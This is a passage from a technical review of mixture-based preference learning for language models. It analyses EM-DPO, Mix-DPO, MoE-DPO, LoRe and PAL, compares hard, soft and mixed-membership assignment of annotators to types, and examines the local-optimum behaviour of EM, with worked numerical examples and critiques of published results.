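Bohne and colleagues say that optimizing the mixture log-likelihood directly makes the gradients highly unstable, and they give this as a reason for using EM. But, as with reward models, EM with one gradient step per round is the same as direct training, and this holds for every batch. Write $P_j = \sum_k \eta_k(x_j)\,p_{jk}$ for the mixture's probability of the recorded choice. With respect to the policies' parameters,

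$$\nabla \log P_j = \frac{1}{P_j}\sum_k \eta_k(x_j)\,\nabla p_{jk} = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k(x_j)\,p_{jk}}{P_j}\,\nabla \log p_{jk} = \sum_k \gamma_{jk}\,\nabla \log p_{jk}$$

The middle step uses $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The right-hand side is the gradient for step 3, with the responsibilities held constant. The two updates therefore match exactly, including the noise from the choice of comparisons. The same calculation for the gate gives $\sum_k \gamma_{jk} \nabla \log \eta_k(x_j)$, which is the classifier update in step 5.

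The published loop draws a new batch every round and computes one stochastic gradient per policy. It differs from the direct training that the paper warns against only in how Mix-DPO replaces its weights and in a correction term explained below.

The direct gradient is not especially large either. Its derivative with respect to type $k$'s reward gap is $\gamma_{jk}(1-p_{jk})$, and the sum over types is

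$$\sum_k \gamma_{jk}(1-p_{jk}) = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \eta_k(x_j)\,p_{jk}^2}{P_j} \;\le\; 1 - P_j$$

because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. A single DPO model that gave the choice the same probability would have a derivative of exactly $1-P_j$. If two equally common types give the choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture's total is 0.18 and the single model's is 0.5.

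None of the paper's experiments compares the two kinds of training. Multiplying and dividing very small probabilities could still cause instability, but working with logarithms solves that, as in annotator-level EM.

The loss printed in the paper can cause a different problem because it keeps only $-\sum_k \gamma_{jk} \log p_{jk}$. The paper drops the other term of the lower bound, the divergence between the responsibilities and the mixture weights, on the grounds that it vanishes when the responsibilities are exact. But that divergence is zero only if the comparison gives no information about the type. For two equally weighted types with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the negative log-likelihood is 0.693 and the printed loss is 0.611. If the code blocks gradients from flowing through the responsibilities, the identity holds and the update is still correct. Otherwise the update is wrong. In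 either case, developers should track $\log P_j$ instead of the printed loss.

Bohne and colleagues also offer an alternative to the E-step that samples an approximate type for each comparison with the Gumbel-softmax method, a random draw that gradients can pass through. This seems unnecessary for small K, where the exact sum takes a few multiplications and sampling only adds noise.

### The correction term

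In EM-DPO, a type's implied reward depends only on its own policy. Bohne and colleagues also combine the K policies into one mixture policy, $\sum_k \eta_k \pi_k$, and define a single reward for it:

$$R(x,y) = \log \sum_k \eta_k(x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)}$$

They then look for the policies that earn the highest average $R$, minus $\beta$ times each policy's divergence from its reference policy, weighted by $\eta_k$. Their derivation trains each policy on a corrected reward,

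$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \log \frac{c_k(x,y)}{\eta_k(x)}, \qquad c_k(x,y) = \frac{\eta_k(x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)}}{\sum_l \eta_l(x)\,e^{r_l(x,y)}}$$

where $c_k$ is type $k$'s share of the sum inside $R$. Solving for the implied reward gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_k(x) + \log \frac{c_k(x,y)}{\eta_k(x)}$$

The last term depends on $r_k$, so the formula defines the reward partly in terms of itself. By the definition of $c_k$, $\log(c_k/\eta_k) = r_k - R$, and substituting this into the corrected reward gives $\tilde r_k = R$ for every type. The implied-reward formula then reduces to $R = \beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_k$, which leaves the separate rewards $r_k$ undetermined.

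If the types share a reference policy, they all have the same best policy under this objective. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of −1, and one that gives the reverse. Then $R$ is 0.43 for both responses, and each policy learns that A and B are equally good, which is the compromise a mixture is supposed to avoid.

Another problem is that the loop computes the correction from the previous rewards. If the two policies imply reward gaps of 1 and −1 and the stored gaps are the same, the update adds them and stores 2 and −2. A second update on the same comparison stores 3 and −3. The types' probabilities of choosing A have then gone from 73% and 27% to 95% and 5%, so the types look increasingly distinct in the E-step even though neither policy has changed.

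Theorem 4, which gives the best policy for each type, is inconsistent about which reward it uses. The solution in the main text multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r_k/\beta}$, with the uncorrected reward, but its normalizing constant uses the corrected reward, so the probabilities don't generally add up to one. The appendix proof uses the corrected reward in both places, and the implied-reward formula follows from that proof, so the version in the main text is probably a mistake.

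The uncorrected version is more useful because it is ordinary DPO for each type. The poster *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, by Bohne, Polak and colleagues, also shows this version, but multiplies each type's DPO loss by $\eta_k(x)$ instead of the responsibility. With fixed weights, every policy would then train on the same data with the same emphasis, so the types could never learn different preferences. The safest implementation leaves out the correction, uses each policy's implied reward as $r_k$, and weights its DPO loss by the responsibilities.

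### Three reward signals on film reviews

In the main test of Mix-DPO, Bohne and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They generated continuations for 25,000 prompts from the IMDb review dataset and labeled preferences with three automatic scores, for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The mixture has three output heads (final layers that predict the next word) on one shared network, and the mixture weights start at ⅓. The table shows average scores on 10,000 test prompts, with nearly all standard errors below 0.01.

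| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mixture of three heads | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Head 0 alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Mixture, weights fixed at ⅓ | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Mixture of three separate models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.232 |

The mixture scores higher than plain DPO on sentiment and grammar but 0.037 lower on informativeness, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. It also scores lower on informativeness than any of its own heads. Choosing one head at random for each review would give the average of the heads' scores, 0.377, which is above plain DPO. An appendix table labels the mixture row "Avg. Heads", so the mixture probably averaged the heads' predictions at every word. Text generated this way need not score like text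 from a single head. The lower informativeness score may therefore come from how the mixture generates text rather than from what the heads learned.

The main text gives the mixture of separate models a grammar score of 0.465, but the appendix gives 0.232. The 0.465 is almost certainly an error, because the three models individually score 0.232, 0.198 and 0.243, and the other two columns match between the tables.

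Learning the weights instead of fixing them at ⅓ made little difference. The heads' outputs differ after training, but the heads don't match the signals one to one. Heads 0 and 1 are about equally informative, and Heads 0 and 2 have similar grammar scores.

### What responsibilities near one third mean

Bohne and colleagues tracked each head's average responsibility for comparisons from its corresponding signal. The averages started at about 0.33. Head 0 fell to about 0.31, Head 1 settled around 0.34, and Head 2 rose to 0.35. They interpret this as clear separation, but the averages differ very little.

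With equal weights, a responsibility of 0.35 means that the head gives the recorded choice a probability about 8% higher than the other two heads do on average, such as 0.54 against 0.50. Even with perfect separation, the right head's average responsibility would be below 1, because the heads for the other signals often agree with the choice. If the three signals were independent and annotators followed them exactly, each of the other two heads would agree half the time. The right head's responsibility would then be 1, ½ or ⅓ with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which averages 0.58. Head 2 moved about 7% of the way from 0.33 to 0.58, and Head 0 moved in the wrong direction.

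The three figures also average exactly one third, as they would under random assignment. If they are instead averages over all the data, they have to add up to one regardless of what the heads learned. Either way, they aren't evidence that EM sorted the comparisons by signal.

The paper suggests optional penalties that flatten the responsibilities early in training, so that no type takes over, and sharpen them later. These penalties replace each $p_{jk}$ in the E-step with $p_{jk}^{1/\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives flatter responsibilities. The published formula for $\alpha$ has the wrong sign on the two entropy penalties. For example, with equal mixture weights, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a coefficient of 1 on the divergence from the mixture weights, and no entropy penalty, the E-step reproduces Bayes' rule and gives the first type a responsibility of 0.70. Adding a flattening penalty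 of 0.5 should raise $\alpha$ to 1.5 and lower that responsibility to 0.64, but the published formula lowers $\alpha$ to 0.5 and raises the responsibility to 0.84. Even with the sign corrected, sharpening makes the responsibilities more extreme without adding evidence about the type.

### Film reviews and book reviews

Bohne and colleagues tested MoE-DPO on the 25,000 film comparisons combined with 25,000 comparisons of Amazon book reviews. In both halves, the preferred reviews are the positive ones. The gate is a linear classifier. They first trained it on the true labels until it distinguished film prompts from book prompts with about 65% accuracy, then either froze it or trained it together with two output heads.

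| Policy | Film sentiment | Book sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| Two heads, frozen gate | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Two heads, trained gate | 0.639 | 0.734 |

The standard errors are about 0.005, so these gains are real. Training the gate helped on books and made it better at recognizing the source of a prompt. But the experiment doesn't test whether the method can discover hidden types, because the gate started from the labels. Both groups also want positive reviews, so they don't disagree, and pooling their comparisons shouldn't confuse a single model.

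MoE-DPO's gains may come partly from adding heads. Mix-DPO, which has no gate, raised film sentiment by 0.044 over plain DPO in the first experiment, about as much as MoE-DPO did here. Comparing MoE-DPO with a mixture that has the same two heads and constant weights would show how much the gate contributes.

The poster describes a more relevant test, in which GPT-4 labeled 10,000 prompts from the viewpoints of four types of users, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. It reports that MoE-DPO on Llama 3.2 1B achieved higher win rates, with GPT-4o as the judge, and produced specialized policies.

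### Later mixtures without annotator IDs

Li and colleagues' comparison of their MoPLEx method with earlier mixtures gives the clearest evidence on how well pairwise mixtures assign single records to types. On UltraFeedback, where the four types are evaluation criteria, EM-DPO, MaxMin-RLHF and *MiCRo* (2025), a mixture of reward models, assigned 27% of held-out rankings to the right type, compared with 25% for random guessing. MoPLEx, which uses the full rankings and adds generated responses, reached 71%.

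On PERSONA, which has 12 types, the three pairwise mixtures reached 18–20% accuracy and MoPLEx reached 57%. The pairwise scores are probably close to chance. Guessing would normally give about 8%, but Li and colleagues match the inferred types to the true ones in whatever way gives the highest accuracy. With only 258 test rankings spread over 12 types, random labels would probably score close to 18% after this matching.

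The failed mixtures also predicted choices poorly, with a ranking accuracy of 50–53% on PERSONA compared with 58% for a single DPO model. This is probably because splitting the data among 12 models leaves each with too little. Li and colleagues assign types to rankings, so EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF presumably didn't have the repeated comparisons per annotator that they were designed for.

After fitting the mixture, *MiCRo* trains a router on 50 labeled examples per attribute to choose among the reward heads based on a description of what the user wants. Such a router can work even when the choices alone don't reveal the type, but it needs some labels.

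*Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) used prompt-dependent types inside DPO a few months before MoE-DPO. Its types are learned vectors, called codes, and a weighted blend of them shifts the model's final hidden state before it predicts the next word. One small network predicts the blend from the prompt. A second network, which replaces Bayes' rule, predicts it from the two responses and the recorded choice. The loss penalizes the difference between the two predictions with a weight of 0.05 instead of 1, so the training objective is no longer a true lower bound on the log-likelihood.

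On 1,000 test comparisons, the codes raised DPO's accuracy from 69.3% to 70.8% for Llama3-8B and from 71.9% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B, but lowered it from 70.1% to 69.9% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. With standard errors of about 1.4 points, none of these differences is decisive. Gong and colleagues also reversed some of the training labels, and the codes helped most when half were reversed. But they marked the prompts whose labels were reversed, so the experiment tests whether the model can use information in the prompt, not whether it can find hidden types. They leave differences between groups of people to future work.

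Most of the 2026 methods that work without annotator IDs are for control tasks. *PrefMoE* (2026) spreads each comparison over several reward models with soft weights and trains on labels from 100 annotators. Four models gave most of the benefit, and the gains were larger with these annotators than with smaller, more homogeneous groups. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses principal component analysis to find a few directions along which preferences vary, then places each new user along these directions with a few questions. It therefore doesn't have to infer anyone's type from a single anonymous choice.

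*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), a different method from Mix-DPO, trains one policy and lets $\beta$, which controls how consistently people choose the better response, vary randomly between comparisons. Like the reliability numbers in the first section, a positive $\beta$ can't reverse a ranking, so the method can't represent people who want opposite things.

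## Choosing hard, soft or mixed-membership assignment

Even when a dataset has annotator IDs, "annotator C is 60% type 1" can mean two things. Under soft assignment, C has a single type, which is type 1 with probability 0.6, and more answers from C would push that probability toward 0 or 1. Under mixed membership, C is a blend of types, and more answers would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Hard assignment drops the percentage, puts C in type 1, and trains type 1's model on all of C's answers.

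Soft assignment can predict an annotator's choices less accurately than mixed membership, as the three-annotator example shows. C chose the longer response in 3 of 5 comparisons, and the starting models chose it with probabilities of 0.73 (type 1) and 0.38 (type 2). Suppose C answers 45 more questions in the same proportion, for 30 longer choices out of 50. Soft assignment then raises type 1's responsibility for C from 0.58 to 0.95. It predicts that C will choose the longer response 71% of the time, which gives C's answers a lower average log-probability than predicting 50% would. A blend of 63% type 1 and 37% type 2 predicts the correct 60%.

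### What hard assignment maximizes

Statisticians call the hard version classification EM, which Celeux and Govaert (1992), in *A classification EM algorithm for clustering and two stochastic versions*, applied to clustering. It has the same E-step as ordinary EM, but before the M-step it sets each annotator's largest responsibility to 1 and the others to 0. Celeux (2018), in *EM Methods for Finite Mixtures*, points out that this maximizes a different quantity, the likelihood of the answers and the assigned types together:

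$$\ell_c = \sum_i \Big[\log \eta_{z_i} + \sum_j \log p_{ijz_i}\Big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the type assigned to annotator $i$. MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm maximizes the same expression without the mixture weights. By Bayes' rule, $\ell_c$ differs from the ordinary log-likelihood $\ell$ by one term:

$$\ell_c = \ell + \sum_i \log \gamma_{iz_i}$$

The extra term is zero when every annotator belongs to their assigned type with probability 1, and negative otherwise. Hard assignment therefore sacrifices some fit to get models that make annotators easier to sort, and these models are usually further apart.

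Soft EM has no such incentive, because the lower bound it maximizes includes the entropy of the responsibilities, $-\sum_k \gamma_{ik}\log\gamma_{ik}$, which is highest when they are equal across types. Without the entropy, the bound would be linear in the responsibilities, and maximizing it would assign each annotator entirely to one type.

In the three-annotator example, no annotator changes type after the first hard refit, so hard EM stops at reward weights of 0.85 and −1.39, a gap between the types of about 2.2. Soft EM ends with a gap of about 1.6.

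| Final solution | Ordinary log-likelihood | Classification log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | −10.30 | −10.52 |
| Soft | −10.24 | −10.65 |

Each method does better on its own objective. Under hard assignment, type 2 matches B, who chose the longer response in one of five comparisons. Under soft assignment, type 2 also gives partial weight to C's answers, which pull it toward the middle.

### How much hard assignment exaggerates

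Celeux warns that classification EM gives biased estimates and that the bias grows as the types overlap more. We can calculate the bias in a simple case. Suppose two equally common types choose the first response with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ on every question, and each annotator answers $m$ questions. Starting from two opposed models, hard assignment puts the annotators who mostly chose the first response in type 1 and the rest in type 2. With unlimited annotators, the estimate of type 1's probability of choosing the first response converges to $\tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}\,|X/m - \tfrac12|$, where $X$ is the number of times a type 1 annotator chooses the first response. The estimate for type 2 is one minus this.

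| True probabilities | Type 1's estimate, 5 answers each | 15 answers each | 50 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (a single type) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first row, everyone answers at random, yet hard assignment finds two opposed types. With five answers per annotator, it can hardly distinguish this population from one with two mildly different types. More annotators don't help, because the error comes from sorting people by the noise in their answers. Given enough annotators, a soft fit that maximizes its likelihood recovers the true probabilities in every row.

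Rare types make the problem worse. Suppose 90% of annotators choose the first response with probability 0.7 and 10% with probability 0.3, and each answers five questions. If MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm starts from the correct models, it assigns everyone who chose the first response at most twice to the rare type. This group is 23% of annotators, and 64% of its members belong to the majority type. Refitting changes no assignments, so the loop stops. The rare type's estimated probability of choosing the first response is 0.31, which happens to be close to the true 0.3. But its reward model would learn other preferences, such as those about tone or formatting, mostly from majority annotators.

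Including the correct mixture weights improves the assignments but does not reduce the exaggeration. The rare group then consists of people who chose the first response at most once. They make up 8% of the population, and about a third of them belong to the majority type. The group's estimated probability of choosing the first response is 0.15 instead of 0.3, which doubles the strength of the rare type's preference in terms of reward.

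Developers who want each annotator's comparisons to train only one model, without weights in the loss, can use stochastic EM instead. It draws each annotator's type at random, with the responsibilities as probabilities, so B would have about a 6% chance of being assigned to type 1 in the first round. The random draws add noise to each round. Celeux explains that the estimates keep fluctuating around a value close to the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that averaging them over many rounds gives a usable answer.

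### A separate type for each comparison

Mixed membership gives annotator $i$ a set of membership shares $\pi_{i1}, \dots, \pi_{iK}$ that add up to one. In the version closest to the mixtures so far, the annotator draws a type from these shares for each comparison and answers as that type would:

$$L_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{ik}\, p_{ijk}$$

If all annotators had the same shares, this would be the likelihood of Mix-DPO. Separate shares for each annotator require annotator IDs.

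The updates follow from the general recipe for EM, with the type of each comparison as the missing information. The E-step applies Bayes' rule to one comparison at a time, using the annotator's own shares as the prior:

$$\gamma_{ijk} = \frac{\pi_{ik}\,p_{ijk}}{\sum_l \pi_{il}\,p_{ijl}}$$

The M-step sets each share to the average responsibility over the annotator's comparisons and refits each model with one weight per comparison:

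$$\pi_{ik} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j \gamma_{ijk}, \qquad \text{model } k \text{ minimizes } -\sum_i\sum_j \gamma_{ijk}\log p_{ijk}$$

EM's usual guarantee on the log-likelihood applies here too.

If the three annotators start with equal shares of each type, each choice of the longer response has a responsibility of 0.66 for type 1, and each choice of the shorter one has 0.30. Annotator A chose the longer response four times and the shorter one once, so A's share of type 1 is (4 × 0.66 + 0.30)/5 = 0.59. Soft assignment gave A 0.86 because it treats all five answers as evidence about a single type, and the four longer choices outweigh the shorter one. Mixed membership assigns a type to each comparison, so each answer is weak evidence on its own, and the model attributes A's shorter choice mostly to type 2.

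| After one round | Hard | Soft | Type drawn for each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's type 1 figure | 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| B's type 1 figure | 0 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| C's type 1 figure | 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Reward weight, type 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Reward weight, type 2 | −1.39 | −0.53 | −0.58 |

If the models stay fixed and the shares keep updating, A's share rises from 0.59 to 1, because A chose the longer response 80% of the time and even a pure type 1 does so only 73% of the time. If the models also update, the fit can match all three annotators exactly. Any type 1 that chooses the longer response at least 80% of the time, paired with any type 2 that chooses it at most 20% of the time, fits equally well, so five answers per annotator are too few to determine the types. The log-likelihood of this fit is −8.37, higher than the soft mixture's −10.24 only because it adjusts a separate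 share to each annotator's noise.

A prior on the shares limits this. With a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of shares, the update becomes

$$\pi_{ik} = \frac{a-1+\sum_j\gamma_{ijk}}{K(a-1)+m_i}$$

where $a$ is at least 1 and larger values pull the shares toward equality. With $a=2$ and the starting models held fixed, A's share settles at 0.66 instead of 1.

Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend discrete types because these are easier to interpret and can be identified with limited data. The example above supports the second reason.

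### Blended rewards in LoRe and PAL

Drawing a type for each comparison describes someone who switches between standards. Other people want a compromise, and a better model for them has one reward function that is a weighted sum of K basis rewards:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^K v_{ik}\, r_k(x,y), \qquad v_{ik}\ge 0, \quad \sum_k v_{ik}=1$$

Suppose type 1 assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 0 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and type 2 assigns 0, 2 and 3. An annotator who uses each type's rewards half the time would choose the medium answer 26% of the time, the same as either type alone. If the annotator instead averaged the two types' rewards, the medium answer would score 2 and the others 1.5, so the annotator would choose it 45% of the time.

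Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt this model from recommender systems, which often assume that a table of every user's rewards for every item is the product of two much smaller tables, one of user weights and one of basis rewards. A language model has too many possible prompts and responses for any table, so LoRe computes the basis rewards with a network. The simplest version adds a linear layer to a frozen reward model. The others add a small network, or also adjust the earlier layers with adapters. Training minimizes

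$$\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_k v_{ik}\big[r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

over the network and all the annotators' weights at once. This needs no EM, because the weights are ordinary parameters. With no hidden type to sum over, there is nothing for an E-step to estimate, and gradient descent can update everything together. The factor $1/m_i$ gives every annotator the same influence on the basis rewards, unlike the M-step for reward mixtures.

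For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the K weights. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. The weights can also come from known facts about the person. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Lee and colleagues that uses such facts to calculate an annotator's reward through a low-rank matrix, so it can make predictions for someone who has made no comparisons.

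Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model in psychology, which assumes that people prefer whichever option lies closer to their own ideal in some feature space. PAL places each user's ideal point at a weighted average of K prototypes and learns the feature space from the comparisons. It calls this mixture modeling, but the users are blends, so it isn't a mixture in the sense of the earlier sections. It has two versions:

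- In Model B, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and a response scores higher the better it aligns with the user's ideal point. Bose and colleagues show that this is a special case of a weighted sum of basis rewards.
- In Model A, the prototypes are fixed. The model averages them, passes the average through a network, and measures the squared distance from there to the response. If that network were linear, Model A would also be a weighted sum of basis rewards, one for the closeness to each prototype. With a nonlinear network, it is not.

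PAL starts training Model A with random prototypes and random user weights. For each small batch of comparisons, it calculates the users' ideal points and their distances to both responses, then updates the network, prototypes and user weights together to reduce the loss. A new user can start with the average of the existing users' weights. The PAL paper is a better source for Model A than Bose and colleagues' summary, which defines the reward as the squared distance without the minus sign. With the logistic loss, that formula would favor the responses furthest from the user's ideal point.

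The weights in these models are harder to interpret than responsibilities. In the three-annotator example, basis rewards of 1.39 and −1.39 per unit of length give A a weight of 1 on the first. Basis rewards of 3 and −3 predict exactly the same choices but give A a weight of 0.73. Fitting weights to each annotator can also cause overfitting. If everyone answered five such questions at random, one person in 16 would give the same answer all five times, and the loss would keep falling as the basis rewards moved apart to fit those people. LoRe's loss, as printed, has no penalty to prevent this, so developers with few comparisons per annotator should add one or stop training early.

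### Whether soft EM has better guarantees

Chidambaram and colleagues say that EM-DPO has better theoretical guarantees than two hard-clustering methods, MaxMin-RLHF and a 2024 method by Park and colleagues that, like EM-DPO, avoids explicit reward models. They do not prove this, so the claim depends on the general theory of EM.

Neither classification EM nor soft EM is clearly better as an optimization procedure. Classification EM never lowers its own objective, because each reassignment picks the best type for every annotator and each refit improves the models. With exact refits, it also stops after finitely many rounds, since there are only finitely many ways to sort the annotators. Soft EM never lowers the ordinary likelihood, but it may take many rounds. Both can stop at a poor solution.

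The main advantage of soft EM is that its objective has its maximum near the true parameters when there are many annotators. Celeux summarizes a 1984 theorem by Redner and Walker that, for mixtures of exponential-family distributions, EM converges to the correct maximum-likelihood estimate given enough data and a starting point close enough to that estimate. Hard assignment can move away from the true parameters even when it starts there, as it does in the 0.7 and 0.3 example with five answers per annotator.

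The theorem also requires every type to have a positive mixture weight, and the data to carry information about every parameter. The second condition fails if the fit uses more types than exist, because two identical types can split their mixture weight in any way without changing the likelihood. EM-DPO used four policies on the MPI data, which contain three personalities, so the theorem would not apply there even if the models were much simpler. Chidambaram and colleagues list sensitivity to initialization and possible convergence to saddle points as limitations, and leave EM's convergence with language models to future research. They are right about which objective is better, but that doesn't guarantee that EM-DPO will optimize it.

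### When the choice matters

The choice between hard and soft assignment matters less when each annotator answers more comparisons. With types at 0.7 and 0.3, the bias in the table above is about 0.05 with five answers per annotator and less than 0.01 with 15. Celeux considers classification EM useful for well-separated components, where it converges quickly to reasonable solutions. The components in the test of MaxMin-RLHF's clustering were probably well separated, since the algorithm sorted all the simulated users correctly. A soft fit would have given nearly the same models.

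The choice between soft and mixed membership matters more when each annotator has made more comparisons, because a few answers can't show that someone is a blend. With the starting models, an estimate of C's membership share has a standard error of about 0.62 after five answers, which is too large to be useful, and 0.20 after 50. Soft assignment therefore seems the best default when annotators have made around ten comparisons or fewer. With several dozen each, developers should also fit a blended-reward model and compare how well it and soft assignment predict held-out answers from the same people.

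Chen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that rigid annotator rubrics remove differences in preference. On data collected with such rubrics, all forms of assignment should give nearly the same predictions as a single model.

Published comparisons on preference data don't isolate the effect of the assignment method very well. EM-DPO was more accurate than Cluster DPO on the MPI data, but Cluster DPO is not classification EM, because it never revises its groups using the fitted models.

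In Li and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, soft EM-DPO and hard MaxMin-RLHF both did barely better than chance, so those tests probably couldn't show which was better. Nguyen and Zhang give the cleanest evidence. They found that random assignment gave worse estimates than responsibility weights, though they tested rankings of fixed items, not language-model responses. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts the choices of unseen users better than earlier methods, but a gain over other personalized models doesn't show that blending rewards caused it. A direct test would start hard and soft EM from the same models, with the same K and number of training steps, and change only the E-step.

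## Starting values and local optima

EM improves its starting models but seldom reaches a very different solution. The starting models therefore largely determine which types a run finds, and two runs on the same data with the same K can find different types.

### Identical starting models

If all K types start as copies of one model, they receive the same update in every round and never separate. In the three-annotator example, two types that share any starting reward weight both move to 0.13 after one round. A single model would learn the same weight from the data, where annotators chose the longer response in 8 of 15 comparisons. The log-likelihood then stays at −10.36 in further rounds. Unequal mixture weights don't help, since they only give each copy a different amount of the same data.

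Chidambaram and colleagues start EM-DPO with a K-means assignment, which breaks the tie between the K copies listed in Algorithm 1 only if the run begins with an M-step. Algorithm 1 puts the E-step first, so a developer who loads the copies and follows that order would replace the K-means assignment with equal responsibilities.

Small accidental differences can hide the problem. If each copy trains separately and sees the data in a different order, the copies differ slightly after the first refit, and EM may amplify the difference. How quickly it does so depends on how much the annotators disagree. Suppose length is the only feature, annotator $i$ chose the longer response $n_i$ times out of $m$, and $p$ is the pooled share of longer choices. If two equally common types start very close to the single-model solution, an exact round of EM multiplies the gap between them by

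$$g = \frac{\sum_i (n_i - mp)^2}{\sum_i m\,p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the variation between annotators in the data, and the denominator is the variation that chance would produce if everyone had the same preferences. In the three-annotator example, the numerator is 4.67 and the denominator is 3.73, so $g$ is 1.25. A gap of 0.01 between the reward weights becomes 0.0125 after one round and takes more than 20 rounds to reach 1. The single-model solution is a saddle point here. Moving the types apart raises the likelihood, but EM cannot separate types that start exactly equal.

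When two equally common types choose the longer response with probabilities $p_1$ and $1-p_1$, the expected value of $g$ is $1 + (m-1)(2p_1-1)^2$.

| Answers per annotator | Growth per round, types at 0.7 and 0.3 | Rounds to widen the gap tenfold | Growth per round, types at 0.6 and 0.4 | Rounds to widen the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never | 1 | never |
| 2 | 1.16 | 16 | 1.04 | 59 |
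| 5 | 1.64 | 5 | 1.16 | 16 |
| 15 | 3.24 | 2 | 1.56 | 5 |

The first row restates the earlier identifiability result. With one two-way choice per annotator, annotators differ exactly as much as chance would produce, so fitting the data does not separate the types. The same holds for Mix-DPO whenever a single model can match the pooled win rates, because Mix-DPO treats every comparison as if it came from a different person. Heads that start alike can then separate only through training noise.

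### What the theory guarantees

EM never lowers the log-likelihood as long as the M-step doesn't lower its objective, but this doesn't determine where EM ends up. Nguyen and Zhang cite a 1983 result by Wu for the guarantee that EM converges to a stationary point. A stationary point need not be a local maximum, as starting from identical components shows.

In a Bradley-Terry mixture, if all of a type's annotators agree on some kind of pair, the likelihood keeps rising as that type's reward gap for those pairs grows, so the fit may not settle at a finite value. A small penalty on the size of the reward weights prevents this.

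More data does not remove poor local maxima. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves this for mixtures of normal distributions, even when the components are equally common and far apart and the data are unlimited. For any number of components greater than two, some mixture has a local maximum whose log-likelihood is lower than that of the true parameters by an arbitrarily large amount. In the construction, one fitted center covers two true components while two fitted centers share the third. The likelihood is lower everywhere on the boundary of a small region around this arrangement than at the arrangement itself, so the region must contain a local maximum.

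The theorem is about normal distributions, but preference mixtures can get stuck in the same way. Suppose three equally common types choose the longer response 10%, 30% and 95% of the time, and each annotator answers 50 questions. A run may end with one model at 20% covering the first two types and two models at 95% covering the third. An annotator of the second type who chose the longer response 15 times is about $10^{32}$ times as probable under the model at 20% as under the models at 95%. Both models at 95% therefore have almost no responsibility for annotators outside the third type, and EM's updates barely move them. Compared with one model per type, this fit lowers the log-likelihood by more than 0.6 per annotator, or more than 600 for a thousand annotators, but EM would not leave it in any practical number of rounds.

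Developers can detect this case by calculating the growth factor separately for the annotators of each fitted type. Here it is about 4 for the overloaded type and about 1 for each of the two duplicates. Developers can fix the problem by dropping one duplicate, splitting the overloaded type's annotators into two groups by how they answered, and continuing EM.

Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, describe the region around the best solution from which EM converges to it. They show that with a suitable start, EM comes within statistical error of the maximum-likelihood estimate in fairly few rounds, with high probability. They prove the same for gradient EM, which takes one gradient step instead of doing a full refit and is therefore closer to what developers do with large networks.

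To apply this framework to a particular model, one must know how large the region is. Nguyen and Zhang expect EM to converge to the true parameters of a Plackett-Luce mixture if it starts close enough, the types are distinct enough and the model is correctly specified, but they leave the size of the region open. A September 2026 survey by Fang and colleagues still lists their paper among recent work on learning such mixtures. For neural reward models and policies, the theory gives a reason to look for good starting values but no way to check whether a given start is close enough.

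### Random starts

The simplest way to make the models differ is to assign each annotator to a random type and begin with the M-step. With many annotators, however, the models still start out nearly identical, because each random group contains almost the same mix of true types. Suppose a developer randomly splits a thousand annotators into two groups, each annotator answers five questions, and the true types choose the longer response with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The two models' initial reward weights then typically differ by about 0.07, while the true gap is 1.7. At the growth rate in the table, EM needs at least six rounds to reach the true gap, even with exact refits.

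Training each starting model on a small random group of annotators works better than using a large group. Groups of 10 annotators instead of 500 make the typical gap between starting models about seven times larger, because small groups differ more by chance. The resulting models are poor, but EM refits them on all annotators in the next round. Another option is to fit a single model and add random noise to its weights, as the clustering baseline in *The Sign Estimator* does.

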